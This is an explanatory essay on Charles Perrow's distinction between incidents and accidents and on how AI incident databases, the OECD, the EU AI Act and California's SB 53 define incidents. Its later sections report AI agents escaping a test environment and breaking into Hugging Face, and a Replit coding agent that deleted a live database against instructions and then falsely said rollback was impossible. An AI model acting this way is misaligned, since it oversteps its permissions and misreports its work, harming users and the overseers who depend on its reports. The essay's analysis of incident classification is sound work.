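# Perrow's distinction between incidents and accidents, and the classification of AI failures

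## Perrow's four levels and the line between incident and accident

The American sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished incidents from accidents by how far the damage from a failure spreads. He set out the distinction in *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft and other systems that can kill many people at once. He divided each system into four levels: parts, units, subsystems and the system as a whole. An incident is damage confined to a part or unit, while an accident is damage that reaches a subsystem or the whole system and interrupts the system's output. Engineers, regulators and people who record AI failures use the two words differently, often to mark whether an event hurt anyone.

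Perrow, a specialist in organizations, came to the subject through the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, a reactor there lost much of its cooling water, and over half of its core melted. A presidential commission put most of the blame on the operators. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow argued instead that failures of design, equipment and operation had combined in ways that nobody in the control room could have understood in time. He found no coherent theory of such events in engineering or social science, so he tried to supply one in his book *Normal accidents*, which came out early in 1984, before the gas leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl. According to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), those disasters gave the theory credibility, and investigators began to look for the kind of interaction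 Perrow had described.

### The levels and the two definitions

Perrow illustrates the four levels with a nuclear plant. The smallest level is the part, such as a valve. A unit is a set of parts that together do one job, such as a steam generator, which uses hot water from the reactor to boil a separate supply of water. Several units make up a subsystem. The steam generator, for example, belongs to the secondary cooling system, along with the pumps and pipes that return water to it. The system is the whole plant.

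Perrow's definition of an accident, which Haimes (2004) quotes in full in *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, has two conditions. There must be a failure in a subsystem or the whole system "that damages more than one unit", and the damage must disrupt "the ongoing or future output of the system". Because the definition does not specify a cause, Haimes, a systems engineer, extends it to terrorist attacks, arguing that the consequences for the system can be the same whatever the cause.

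An incident is a failure whose damage is limited to a part or a single unit, even if the plant has to stop. In 1980 a janitor's shirt caught on the handle of a circuit breaker at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia and cut the power to the control rod mechanism. The reactor shut itself down, as its designers intended, and the shutdown cost consumers several hundred thousand dollars, according to *Book Review*, a set of course notes on Perrow's book. In Perrow's sense this was an incident, despite the cost and the lost output, because any damage was limited to a breaker.

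The podcast Talking About Organizations retells the distinction more loosely. It describes an accident as damage after which nobody can use the system again, and an incident as an event in which a shutdown or some other remedy saves the system. This definition of an accident is much narrower than Perrow's. A plant that returns to service after a year of repairs has still had an accident by his wording if damage to more than one unit interrupted its output.

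### What failed and how far it spread

Perrow's second scheme, which readers often confuse with the levels, lists the kinds of component that can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. He shortened the list to the acronym DEPOSE. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) reproduces extracts from the 1999 edition, where the acronym appears on page 8. Supplies and materials would cover the contaminated breathing oxygen that NASA found in a review of its Mercury space flights, and environment would cover a wreck on a river bed.

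DEPOSE lists things that go wrong, and the levels describe how far the damage went, but neither determines the other. An operator's mistake, for instance, can end with a single misplaced valve or with the loss of the plant, so "operator" is not a low level on the scale from part to system.

| Kind of component | Incident in Perrow's sense | Accident in Perrow's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Davis-Besse, 1977: operators cut back the emergency water supply, and the core escaped damage | Three Mile Island, 1979: operators cut back the emergency water supply, and over half of the core melted |
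| Equipment | Davis-Besse: a relief valve stuck open, and operators bypassed it in time | Three Mile Island: a relief valve stuck open and drained the reactor for 140 minutes |
| Design | US missile warning: a routine test message had the same format as an attack warning, and staff identified the false alarm within minutes | Three Mile Island: a panel light showed the command sent to the relief valve and not the valve's position |

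The first two rows are close to a natural experiment. Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Perrow's 1981 article recounts that in September 1977 the same type of valve failed there and the operators made the same choice. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, which gave them time to find the failed valve. Perrow called the event an accident in that article, but it looks like an incident under the definition he published three years later, because the trouble ended before it harmed the core.

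The missile warning case involved two kinds of component, equipment and design. A defective 46-cent chip changed the number of incoming missiles in a test message from zero to two, and bomber crews started their engines. The chip could cause an alarm only because somebody had designed the test message to look like a real warning.

### Engineered safety features

Perrow drew the line between unit and subsystem because most engineered safety features operate there. Designers build in these devices and barriers to stop a local failure from spreading. Perrow's nuclear examples in the 1999 edition include emergency coolant pumps, a reserve supply of coolant, and a wall between the core and the source of its coolant.

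The choice is also practical, because parts and units fail all the time and designers plan for it. According to the 1981 article, ammonia plants, a mature branch of the chemical industry, averaged ten or eleven shutdowns a year and one fire per plant every eleven months. American utilities were sending the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety. A category that included all of these would be of little use in explaining a melted core. When damage reaches a subsystem, however, a barrier that designers built to prevent this has failed or the damage has gone around it.

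The second possibility is harder to guard against. Perrow's example is the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to lie where a cargo tank met the pump room, so oil seeped into the pump room, worked its way past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated in the heat and exploded. No designer had connected the cargo to the engines; they interacted because they were next to each other.

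Safety features also have parts that can fail. In one of the Ranger moon probes, a short circuit in a safety device drained the power supply before the craft arrived. The effect of such a failure depends partly on what Perrow called coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and operators cannot easily isolate a failed component, so recovery depends largely on what the designers planned for. Operators have more room to improvise when a system is loosely coupled.

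### Three Mile Island, level by level

The trouble began in the condensate polisher, a unit that cleans the water in the secondary cooling system. Perhaps a cup of water leaked through a seal, and the leak probably produced the false signal that stopped two pumps. Within seconds the turbine shut down and the plant lost its output, although the only faults were in a seal and the equipment around it.

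Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but they were pumping against two valves that workers had closed for a test two days before and had not reopened. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. Nobody noticed for eight minutes, and in this make of reactor the steam generators could boil dry in two or three.

The reactor had meanwhile shut itself down, but a core keeps producing heat for days after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose in the primary cooling system, the loop of water that runs through the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the light on the control panel showed only that the command to close had been sent. According to *Book Review*, all four failures (the cooling pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and its misleading light) occurred within the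 first thirteen seconds. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* adds that three of the four had happened before, and that the staff could easily have handled any one of them if it had occurred alone.

Up to this point the event was still an incident. Two cooling subsystems had stopped working, but the physical faults were all in parts and units, and another safety feature, the high-pressure injection pumps, had begun to force cold water into the core. The operators then cut the pumps back because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam that absorbs shocks in the pipes, and they had been trained never to let it fill up. They could not see that water in the core was turning to steam, which made the readings misleading, and no instrument measured the water level in the core directly.

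About 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve, roughly a third of what the reactor held. The fuel overheated, and its zirconium casing reacted with the steam to produce hydrogen. About ten hours after the first pump stopped, the hydrogen exploded in the containment building, producing roughly half the pressure the building could in theory withstand.

On Perrow's definition, the incident became an accident about two hours in, when the water fell below the top of the fuel and the core began to break up. The failure of cooling by the thirteenth second is a weaker candidate for the dividing line, because a subsystem can stop working without being damaged. If somebody had bypassed the relief valve in the first hour, as the operators at Davis-Besse did, the plant would probably have come away with only a bad valve and some lost production. In his entry, Perrow credits someone who arrived about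 two hours into the event with the insight that kept the rest of the core from melting.

The exact moment also depends on how the analyst divides the plant into parts, such as whether the core is a unit or a subsystem made of many fuel assemblies. Peter Ladkin, who writes about the classification of aviation accidents, holds that subsystems do not generally form a fixed hierarchy and that a system may have no indivisible "unit" at all. A related note, *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, suggests that the interface between two parts could itself count as a part. These choices hardly matter at Three Mile Island, where the damage ran through most of the core and the reactor never produced power again, but they would matter a good deal for a smaller event that stopped near the line between incident and accident.

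### Harm to people

An event can count as an accident under Perrow's definition even if nobody is hurt, because neither of its conditions requires injury. The reactor at Three Mile Island was ruined, yet supporters of nuclear power could still say afterwards that radiation injuries had directly killed no one in all the years of commercial operation.

Perrow also called some events accidents that may not meet his own definition. When a chemical reactor exploded at Seveso, in northern Italy, in 1976, a safety device protected the plant by releasing dioxin through a stack, and the poison drifted over the neighbouring community. Whether this was an accident by his definition depends on how much else in the plant was damaged, or on extending the system boundary to include the town. In his chapter on mines, he also used the term for the death of a single worker in Wyoming, whom a reversing bulldozer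 ran over and crushed. Nothing in his description suggests damage to a second unit or a halt in production, so the definition, read literally, makes that death an incident.

Perrow classified victims separately, in a scheme that Hess (2024), in *Empathy's Role in Engineering Ethics*, quotes and adapts for teaching engineers. First-party victims are the operators, including maintenance workers, labourers and first-level supervisors. Second-party victims are suppliers or users of the system who have no influence over it, such as ship passengers. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people who live below a dam. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom radiation or a toxic chemical may harm long after the event. Perrow thought that the number of people at risk rises steeply from the first class to the fourth, while their compensation shrinks and they know less about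 the danger. Hess points out that users who are unaware of the risk are really in the position of bystanders, so the boundaries between classes can shift.

The victim classes are separate from the levels, as the DEPOSE components are. The miner in Wyoming was a first-party victim and the residents of Seveso were third-party victims, however the two events are classified. Perrow considered the victims when judging which technologies were too dangerous to keep. He left out operators, treated more than a hundred passenger deaths as a catastrophe, and worried most about systems that could kill bystanders or harm the unborn. He set aside ordinary pollution because a plant can poison its neighbours for years without anything in it failing.

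## Component failure accidents, system accidents and the objections

Perrow further divided accidents by whether anyone could have anticipated how the failures would combine. In a component failure accident, one or more failures are "linked in an anticipated sequence". System accidents, which he also called normal accidents, "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". *Book Review*, which quotes both definitions, adds that "anticipated" means anticipated by the designers and properly trained operators. Both kinds start with the failure of a part and end with damage to a subsystem or more, so the size of the loss does not distinguish them. Nor does "normal" mean frequent, since Perrow remarks in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* that it is normal for people to die, though each of us does it only once.

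Engineers can search for component failure accidents systematically. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a survey of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that an analyst takes one component at a time, lists the ways it might fail and works out the effects. This method is impractical for combinations of failures. A plant with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible sets of three and 41 billion sets of four, and nobody has time to search them all for the few that are dangerous.

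Perrow classified the partial meltdown of the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 as a component failure accident. A safety committee had insisted on an extra safety device, a piece of zirconium sheet that never appeared on the blueprints. The liquid sodium coolant tore the sheet loose and carried it to a place where it blocked the flow, and some of the fuel melted. Any reactor engineer would expect a blockage to have that effect, but nobody expected the blockage itself. The accident therefore falls into a gap between the two definitions, because a single failure with an unforeseen result is neither an anticipated sequence nor an interaction of multiple failures. Perrow's choice suggests that he classified such cases as component failure accidents.

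### Complexity, coupling and frequency

Perrow thought a system was prone to system accidents when it was both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define interactive complexity as the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways that operators either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling leaves operators little time or room to improvise. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can stop the water once the wall gives way, but it is simple enough that the cause of the failure is plain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

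Designers often accept complexity for efficiency. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of production to warm another. A fault in the heat exchanger then upsets both stages, and operators see two sets of symptoms at once. Such complex interactions are a minority in every system. *Book Review* estimates that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are simple in the systems most at risk, compared with 99 percent in others.

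Perrow placed whole industries on these two scales by judgment. He conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had system accidents. To the extent that he did, the accident record cannot also be evidence for the theory. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, who quote the footnote in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), would instead measure these properties in each design. For example, Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designers favour loose coupling.

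Even in nuclear plants, most accidents are component failure accidents. *Book Review* gives Perrow's estimate that 90 percent of the utilities' roughly 3,000 safety reports a year describe incidents and 10 percent describe accidents, and that perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the accidents are system accidents. That makes about 300 accidents a year, including 15 to 30 system accidents. Most of the 300 were presumably minor, because in his 1981 article Perrow mentioned only "at least sixteen" serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island.

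Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not truly system accidents. In the purest system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, whereas designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes in all four of these cases.

### Labels and liability

In 1981 Perrow was using a different set of labels, and he thought that the owners of dangerous plants had strong preferences among them.

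| Label | What happened | What it means for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | A freak event, such as a giant earthquake or simultaneous heart attacks in a pilot and co-pilot | No liability, because no reasonable protection exists |
| Discrete | A single failure of equipment, design or operation, which did not set off others | Limited liability, and a fault the owner can promise to fix |
| Calculated risk | Somebody knew of the danger and chose to run it | Clear liability, so owners avoid admitting that they made a calculation |
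| Normal | Several failures interacted in a way that nobody understood at the time | An admission of liability, and of disasters to come |

The discrete accident roughly corresponds to the later component failure accident, and the normal accident to the system accident. Calculated risk has no counterpart in the later pair. Perrow found the category messy because engineers in a sense calculate every risk they know about, but they cannot calculate the ones they have missed. His examples of calculated risk included the launch-pad fire that killed three Apollo astronauts, a danger officials had reportedly considered and accepted.

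Two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactor, argued at a press conference that it was a discrete accident. The company said that the relief valve was the only equipment that had failed, that the plant had the means to cope with the failure, and that the operators had not followed procedures. Perrow replied that several pieces of equipment had failed, that the design contained a major error, and that the company's own experts at the site had found the event mysterious. In *Accidents, Normal* he criticized investigators more generally for blaming whatever conditions they find after an accident, without checking whether other plants with the same conditions ran safely.

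The word "anticipated" can be disputed in the same way, because somebody has often given a warning. In 1977 Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was considering a similar reactor, wrote a memo describing the mistake that the operators at Three Mile Island would later make with the emergency water. Babcock and Wilcox received the memo eleven months before the accident and replied, two months before it, that its engineers had already considered these matters. Perrow answers that there are so many warnings that the important ones stand out only afterwards. A warning would also have helped the operators only if they had known which kind of accident they were in.

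SINTEF seems to apply a stricter test to the collision of two trains at Åsta, Norway, in 2000. The single-track line had no automatic brake to stop a train that passed a red signal, and the traffic controllers could not reliably reach the drivers. SINTEF doubts that this was a system accident. A similar collision had occurred at Tretten in 1975, and several people had warned of another. But if earlier warnings were enough to rule out a system accident, Three Mile Island would not be one either. A better test is whether the people in charge could have understood the sequence as it unfolded. Two trains heading towards each other on one track are easy to understand, whereas the steam in the reactor core at Three Mile Island misled even experts.

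### Where the analyst draws the boundary

Both of Perrow's distinctions assume that somebody has already divided the system into parts, units and subsystems. If more than one division is valid, two competent analysts can classify the same event differently without either being wrong. Ladkin (1999), who doubts that subsystems form a fixed hierarchy, points to the Airbus A320, where the set of components that controls the elevators changes as computers and hydraulic lines stop working. He also imagines two flight computers that wait forever because each needs a message from the other. Neither computer has failed, so this is a failure of interaction, but an analyst who treats the two computers and the link between them as one component could call it a component failure.

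A related case on the same aircraft shows how an incident can become an accident. Two of the A320's seven flight control computers, the elevator aileron computers, normally operate the surfaces that control pitch and roll. If both stop working, other computers take over, using the spoilers on the wings to roll the aircraft, and the pilots can still control it in every direction.

If the system is everything that controls the aircraft's movement, including the surfaces on the wings and tail, and the two failed computers count as one unit because they do one job, then a single unit has failed and the system still delivers its output. The event is therefore an incident in Perrow's sense. If the system is instead the electrical flight control system alone, and each computer is a unit with hardware and software as its parts, then two units have failed. The electrical system can also do less than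 before, which is why Ladkin counts the event as one of its failure modes. As Leveson and colleagues report Perrow's definition, a drop in output is enough if it calls for prompt repairs, and the loss of both computers surely would. The event is now an accident, although nothing about the aircraft or the flight has changed. Both changes in description are needed, because the tighter boundary alters what counts as output and splitting the pair alters the number of damaged units.

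The choice affects how both people and machinery are classified. According to *Book Review*, a miner sometimes counts as a part, while a shuttle pilot or a reactor operator may count as a subsystem. The same injury could therefore count as damage at the lowest level in one workplace and at the third level in another.

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, extend the objection from single events to the whole theory. They argue that an analyst can define a system so that it did or did not have a normal accident, and that a system that has never had one might still have one in the future. The theory therefore does not appear to be falsifiable. They would still teach it, because society continues to build technology as if the theory were untrue.

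Ladkin has a good reply to the charge that classification is arbitrary, which is that a free choice can have fixed consequences. Anyone may pick 1 and 29, or 5 and 25, as two numbers that add up to 30, but either pair added to 70 makes 100. Similarly, an analyst who states the boundary and the units in advance has to accept the class that follows, and others can check it. Some ways of dividing a system into components are also wrong. Suppose that the spoilers fail to open because of a software error in computers that the analyst left out of the "spoiler system". Every component on the list is working, yet the spoilers have not met their specification, so the list must be incomplete.

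This is enough for comparing events, as long as the analyst uses the same boundary for each one. It does not address the point about clean records, which would require a predicted accident rate. Perrow offered one in 1981, when he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, but "near accidents" is vague enough that the count would be easy to dispute.

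### Accidents in which no component fails

Perrow's definitions of incident and accident both begin with a failure. Leveson and colleagues object that a system can be lost even when every component meets its specification. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, an American probe that crashed in 1999. Its legs generated spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for the equipment. The software, written in line with what its programmers had learned from other engineers, treated the signals as a sign that the craft had landed and shut off the engines too early.

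The objection matters for prevention because engineers often guard against failures by duplicating components, but a second computer running the same software would also have shut off the lander's engines. Leveson and colleagues therefore separate reliability, the probability that a component meets its specified requirements, from safety, freedom from unacceptable losses. They see the same pattern in organizations. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people who designed the ship, laid out the harbour and scheduled the traffic made decisions that could each look correct locally, without knowing how those decisions would combine.

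A defender of Perrow can reply that a component did fail, because design is one of the six DEPOSE components and the designers overlooked how the legs and the software would interact. Leveson and colleagues explain the crash in much the same way. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* also supports this conclusion, because it counts the interface between two parts as a part.

Ladkin supports that move with an example from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. Each of two boxes outputs a zero if it receives a zero, and otherwise outputs nothing. If each box's output is connected to the other's input, the pair may pass zeros back and forth or do nothing at all, and the boxes' specifications do not determine which. If the two inputs are instead connected to each other, and the two outputs to each other, the boxes can only do nothing. The connection must therefore be a component in its own right, and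 it can be at fault.

If every overlooked interaction is a design failure, as the reply holds, then every accident of this kind involves a failure by definition, and the word "failure" becomes uninformative. The lander's crash would also become a single failure with an unforeseen result. It would then fall into the same gap between Perrow's two classes as the loose zirconium at Fermi, even though he wanted the term "system accident" to describe unanticipated interaction. Leveson and colleagues are right about the wording, but Perrow's idea would survive if the definition required an unanticipated interaction and not multiple failures. The definition would then cover the lander.

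### Steady harm

Perrow set ordinary pollution aside, so a factory that poisons a river every day could harm more people than a damaged reactor without ever having an accident in his sense. A 1985 review of his book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called this a rather serious weakness. The reviewer wrote that damage that builds up in small steps "escapes altogether his definition of accidents", and found the omission short-sighted in a writer so concerned about future generations. Perrow gave pollution only a few pages, where he grouped it with large accidents and the cost of rebuilding after a dam failure as "externalities", the social costs of running a system.

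Perrow had good reason to leave pollution out when explaining accidents. Steady emissions come from a decision to run the plant in a certain way, so an investigator has no chain of failures to reconstruct. A regulator can measure the discharge and set a limit without waiting for anything to break. A definition that covered both accidents and pollution would combine two problems with different remedies.

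The omission matters more when Perrow chooses between technologies. He wanted to abandon nuclear power, and the review quotes him naming "safe coal-fired plants" among the alternatives because they had no catastrophic potential. It also quotes Philip Handler, a former president of the US National Research Council, who asked whether a very small chance of a very large catastrophe is more or less acceptable than the near certainty of a few casualties every year. Perrow's scheme cannot settle Handler's question because it leaves out deaths from coal plants' routine smoke.

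## What AI incident databases and laws mean by incident, accident and near miss

The databases and laws that cover AI failures base their definitions on harm to people, which Perrow's definitions do not mention. Most also now use "incident", Perrow's word for contained failures, instead of "accident", even for events that injure people or destroy property.

### Three ways of drawing the line

Perrow distinguishes incidents from accidents by how far damage spreads through the levels of a system, while aviation authorities distinguish them by outcome. The US National Transportation Safety Board defines an accident as an event in the operation of an aircraft in which anyone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect the safety of operations.

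The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* illustrates the aviation rule with a fire in a cockpit. If the crew put it out quickly, the fire is an incident, but if it burns them while they are fighting it, it is an accident. Perrow would classify both fires the same way because the damage to the cockpit is the same, unless he counted the crew as components. The two approaches are more alike in how they treat damage to the aircraft. The safety board does not count the failure of one engine as substantial damage if only that engine is affected, which resembles Perrow's rule for a unit.

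A third approach makes accidents a subset of incidents. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) defines an incident as an unexpected and unwanted departure from a system's normal behaviour, whether or not it causes a loss, and an accident as an incident with a non-trivial loss. If ten cockpit fires broke out and two of them seriously burned someone, Cooke would count ten incidents, including two accidents, while an aviation authority would count eight incidents and two accidents.

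### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI. Its founders modelled it on aviation's shared records of accidents and incidents, which have helped to cut fatalities per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. They hoped it would make AI safer in the same way. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the archive also drew on the CVE programme, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

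The AI Incident Database at first recorded only incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed a second tier, called issues, for risks that had not yet led to an event, and compared the arrangement to databases in aviation and computer security. The match with aviation is loose, because aviation's upper tier, the accident, requires injury or substantial damage, while the AI Incident Database's upper tier, the incident, includes both harm and near harm.

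The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) currently defines an AI incident, in a definition dated 1 October 2026, as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be "alleged" because the editors record public claims and do not rule on them. "Implicated" means roughly that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. The system need not have malfunctioned, so a scam that uses a cloned voice qualifies even if the cloning software worked perfectly.

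The threshold for harm is low. Even a legal filing that somebody later corrected can meet it, but disruption alone cannot. If a chatbot service goes down and thousands of users complain, the editors exclude the outage unless it had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. Perrow's definition depends on what broke, so an outage that damaged several units and stopped the service would be an accident even if users suffered only inconvenience.

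The database can also record some of the steady harm that Perrow set aside. If an employer's screening software rejects one group of applicants for years, editors can enter this as a single incident and date it from the first known harm. A study that finds a statistical disparity without identifying particular decisions counts as an issue rather than an incident.

Under the guide, an event is near harm only if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system interrupted it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the editors treat the event as near harm. They usually do not if the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

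Perrow would have counted the second robot as an incident, because his incidents include safe shutdowns like the one at North Anna. A record that omits such events cannot show how often safeguards work, or whether one has become less reliable. The editors probably could not collect them anyway, since they rely on public sources and a company has little reason to announce that a shutdown worked.

The rule on safeguards also depends on where the system boundary is drawn. Atherton and McGregor allow an AI system to include its human operators and the workflow around it. A passer-by who stops a robot by cutting its power is clearly outside the system, but a worker whose job is to watch the robot and press the stop button is arguably part of it, which would make her action a built-in safeguard.

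### What the taxonomies record

Editors and researchers also classify the events in the database, mainly with two taxonomies. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, has 70 criteria covering the AI system, the sector, the organizations involved, the place and the type of harm. The other, called Goals, Methods and Failures, has 18 criteria and records what the system was for, which techniques it used and why it failed. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur.

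An older edition of the CSET taxonomy defined "accident" differently, as a case in which nobody had intended or expected the harm. It recorded intent separately from whether harm occurred, so an event could be both an accident and a near miss, which is impossible under the aviation rules. The AI Incident Database shows both fields for 100 incidents. Annotators found harm in 41, a near miss in 15 and too little information in 44, and they marked 72 of the 100 as accidents.

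None of these taxonomies has a field for how far damage spread, from part to unit to subsystem to system. Neither does the reporting framework that Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) developed in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. They collected 88 criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29. One is the breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to use across several countries, but this describes how widely people use the system, not how much of it failed. Another is whether several AI systems interacted. This is closer to Perrow's idea of a system accident, though an interaction between two AI systems may be entirely expected.

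### Definitions from the OECD, the EU and California

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes actual harm, which it calls an incident, from potential harm, which it calls a hazard. The 2025 framework keeps these definitions. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of one of four kinds:

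- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses fall outside its definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database includes them if they meet its test for near harm. Of the kinds of harm in the OECD's definition, only the second requires disruption, and it covers only critical infrastructure. The third can apply when nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Perset and colleagues' severity scale runs from hazard to serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, so severity in their framework depends on harm and not on the level of failure.

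The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, similarly defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads directly or indirectly to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or to an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Read literally, "irreversible" could exclude a week-long power cut, whereas Perrow's definition also covers temporary disruption. The European Commission's 2021 proposal also included events that "might have led" to such outcomes, but the final text left out these near misses.

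California set a higher threshold in Senate Bill 53, which the state enacted in September 2025. The law applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
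- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur without harm. Oddly, a single injury is enough for the first and third kinds, but no amount of property damage is.

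Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. An incident reported to the state may therefore never appear in the AI Incident Database, whose editors work from public documents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state found the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Breaking into another company's computers does not by itself satisfy any of the law's four clauses. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*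 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, says that California still needs better information on serious incidents, and notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes. Those are proposals, so the 2025 definition of "critical safety incident" still applies. The law requires an annual review of three definitions concerning which models and companies it covers, but not of this one.

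| Scheme and term | What qualifies | Role of disruption | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrow: incident | Damage that stays within a part or a unit | Output may stop | Included |
| Perrow: accident | Damage to more than one unit, in a subsystem or the whole system, that disrupts output | Required | Included if nobody is hurt |
| US aviation: accident | Death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft | None | Excluded |
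| US aviation: incident | Any other event that affects or could affect safety | None | Included |
| AI Incident Database: incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Counts only if it causes harm | Near harm included |
| AI Incident Database: issue | Alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected | None | Included |
| OECD: AI incident | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Counts for critical infrastructure | Excluded, though a breach of rights is enough |
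| OECD: AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Potential disruption of critical infrastructure counts | Included |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | Counts if serious and irreversible | Excluded, though an infringement of rights is enough |
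| California SB 53: critical safety incident | Injury from a breach of model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | None | Only the deception clause |

### One event under every definition

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application and described the event in public posts. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it still ran commands that deleted records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin read in the agent's messages that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases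 from live ones.

Under the AI Incident Database's definition, this was an incident. The agent destroyed property, which can be intangible according to Atherton and McGregor's guide, and the deletion still happened even though the data was later recovered. The exclusion for working safeguards does not apply, because it concerns events in which a safeguard prevented the harm. Under the OECD's definitions, the event was an incident if data counts as property and a hazard if it does not. Cooke would call it an accident as well as an incident if Lemkin's lost time and work were more than trivial. By analogy with aviation's rules, the event looks like an incident, since nobody was hurt and the damage was repairable.

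Lemkin's case does not meet the threshold in either law. A temporary loss of business contacts is hardly serious harm to property under the EU's definition, and it is far below California's $1 billion threshold. California's deception clause does not cover the false message about the rollback, because the clause concerns deception of the model's developer and Lemkin was a customer. California also did not enact the law until two months later.

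Under Perrow's scheme, the classification of the deletion depends on where the analyst sets the system boundary. If the database was one unit of Lemkin's application, the deletion was an incident, even if the application stopped working. It was an accident if the database was a subsystem made up of several units and their loss interrupted the application's output.

### Near misses and incidents in Perrow's sense

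A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It differs from an incident in Perrow's sense, although the two are easy to confuse because both terms suggest that something worse could have happened. An incident in his sense can kill, as when the bulldozer crushed the miner, and an accident in his sense can leave everyone unhurt. A near miss also need not involve equipment failure. Two aircraft can pass dangerously close while every component on both is working.

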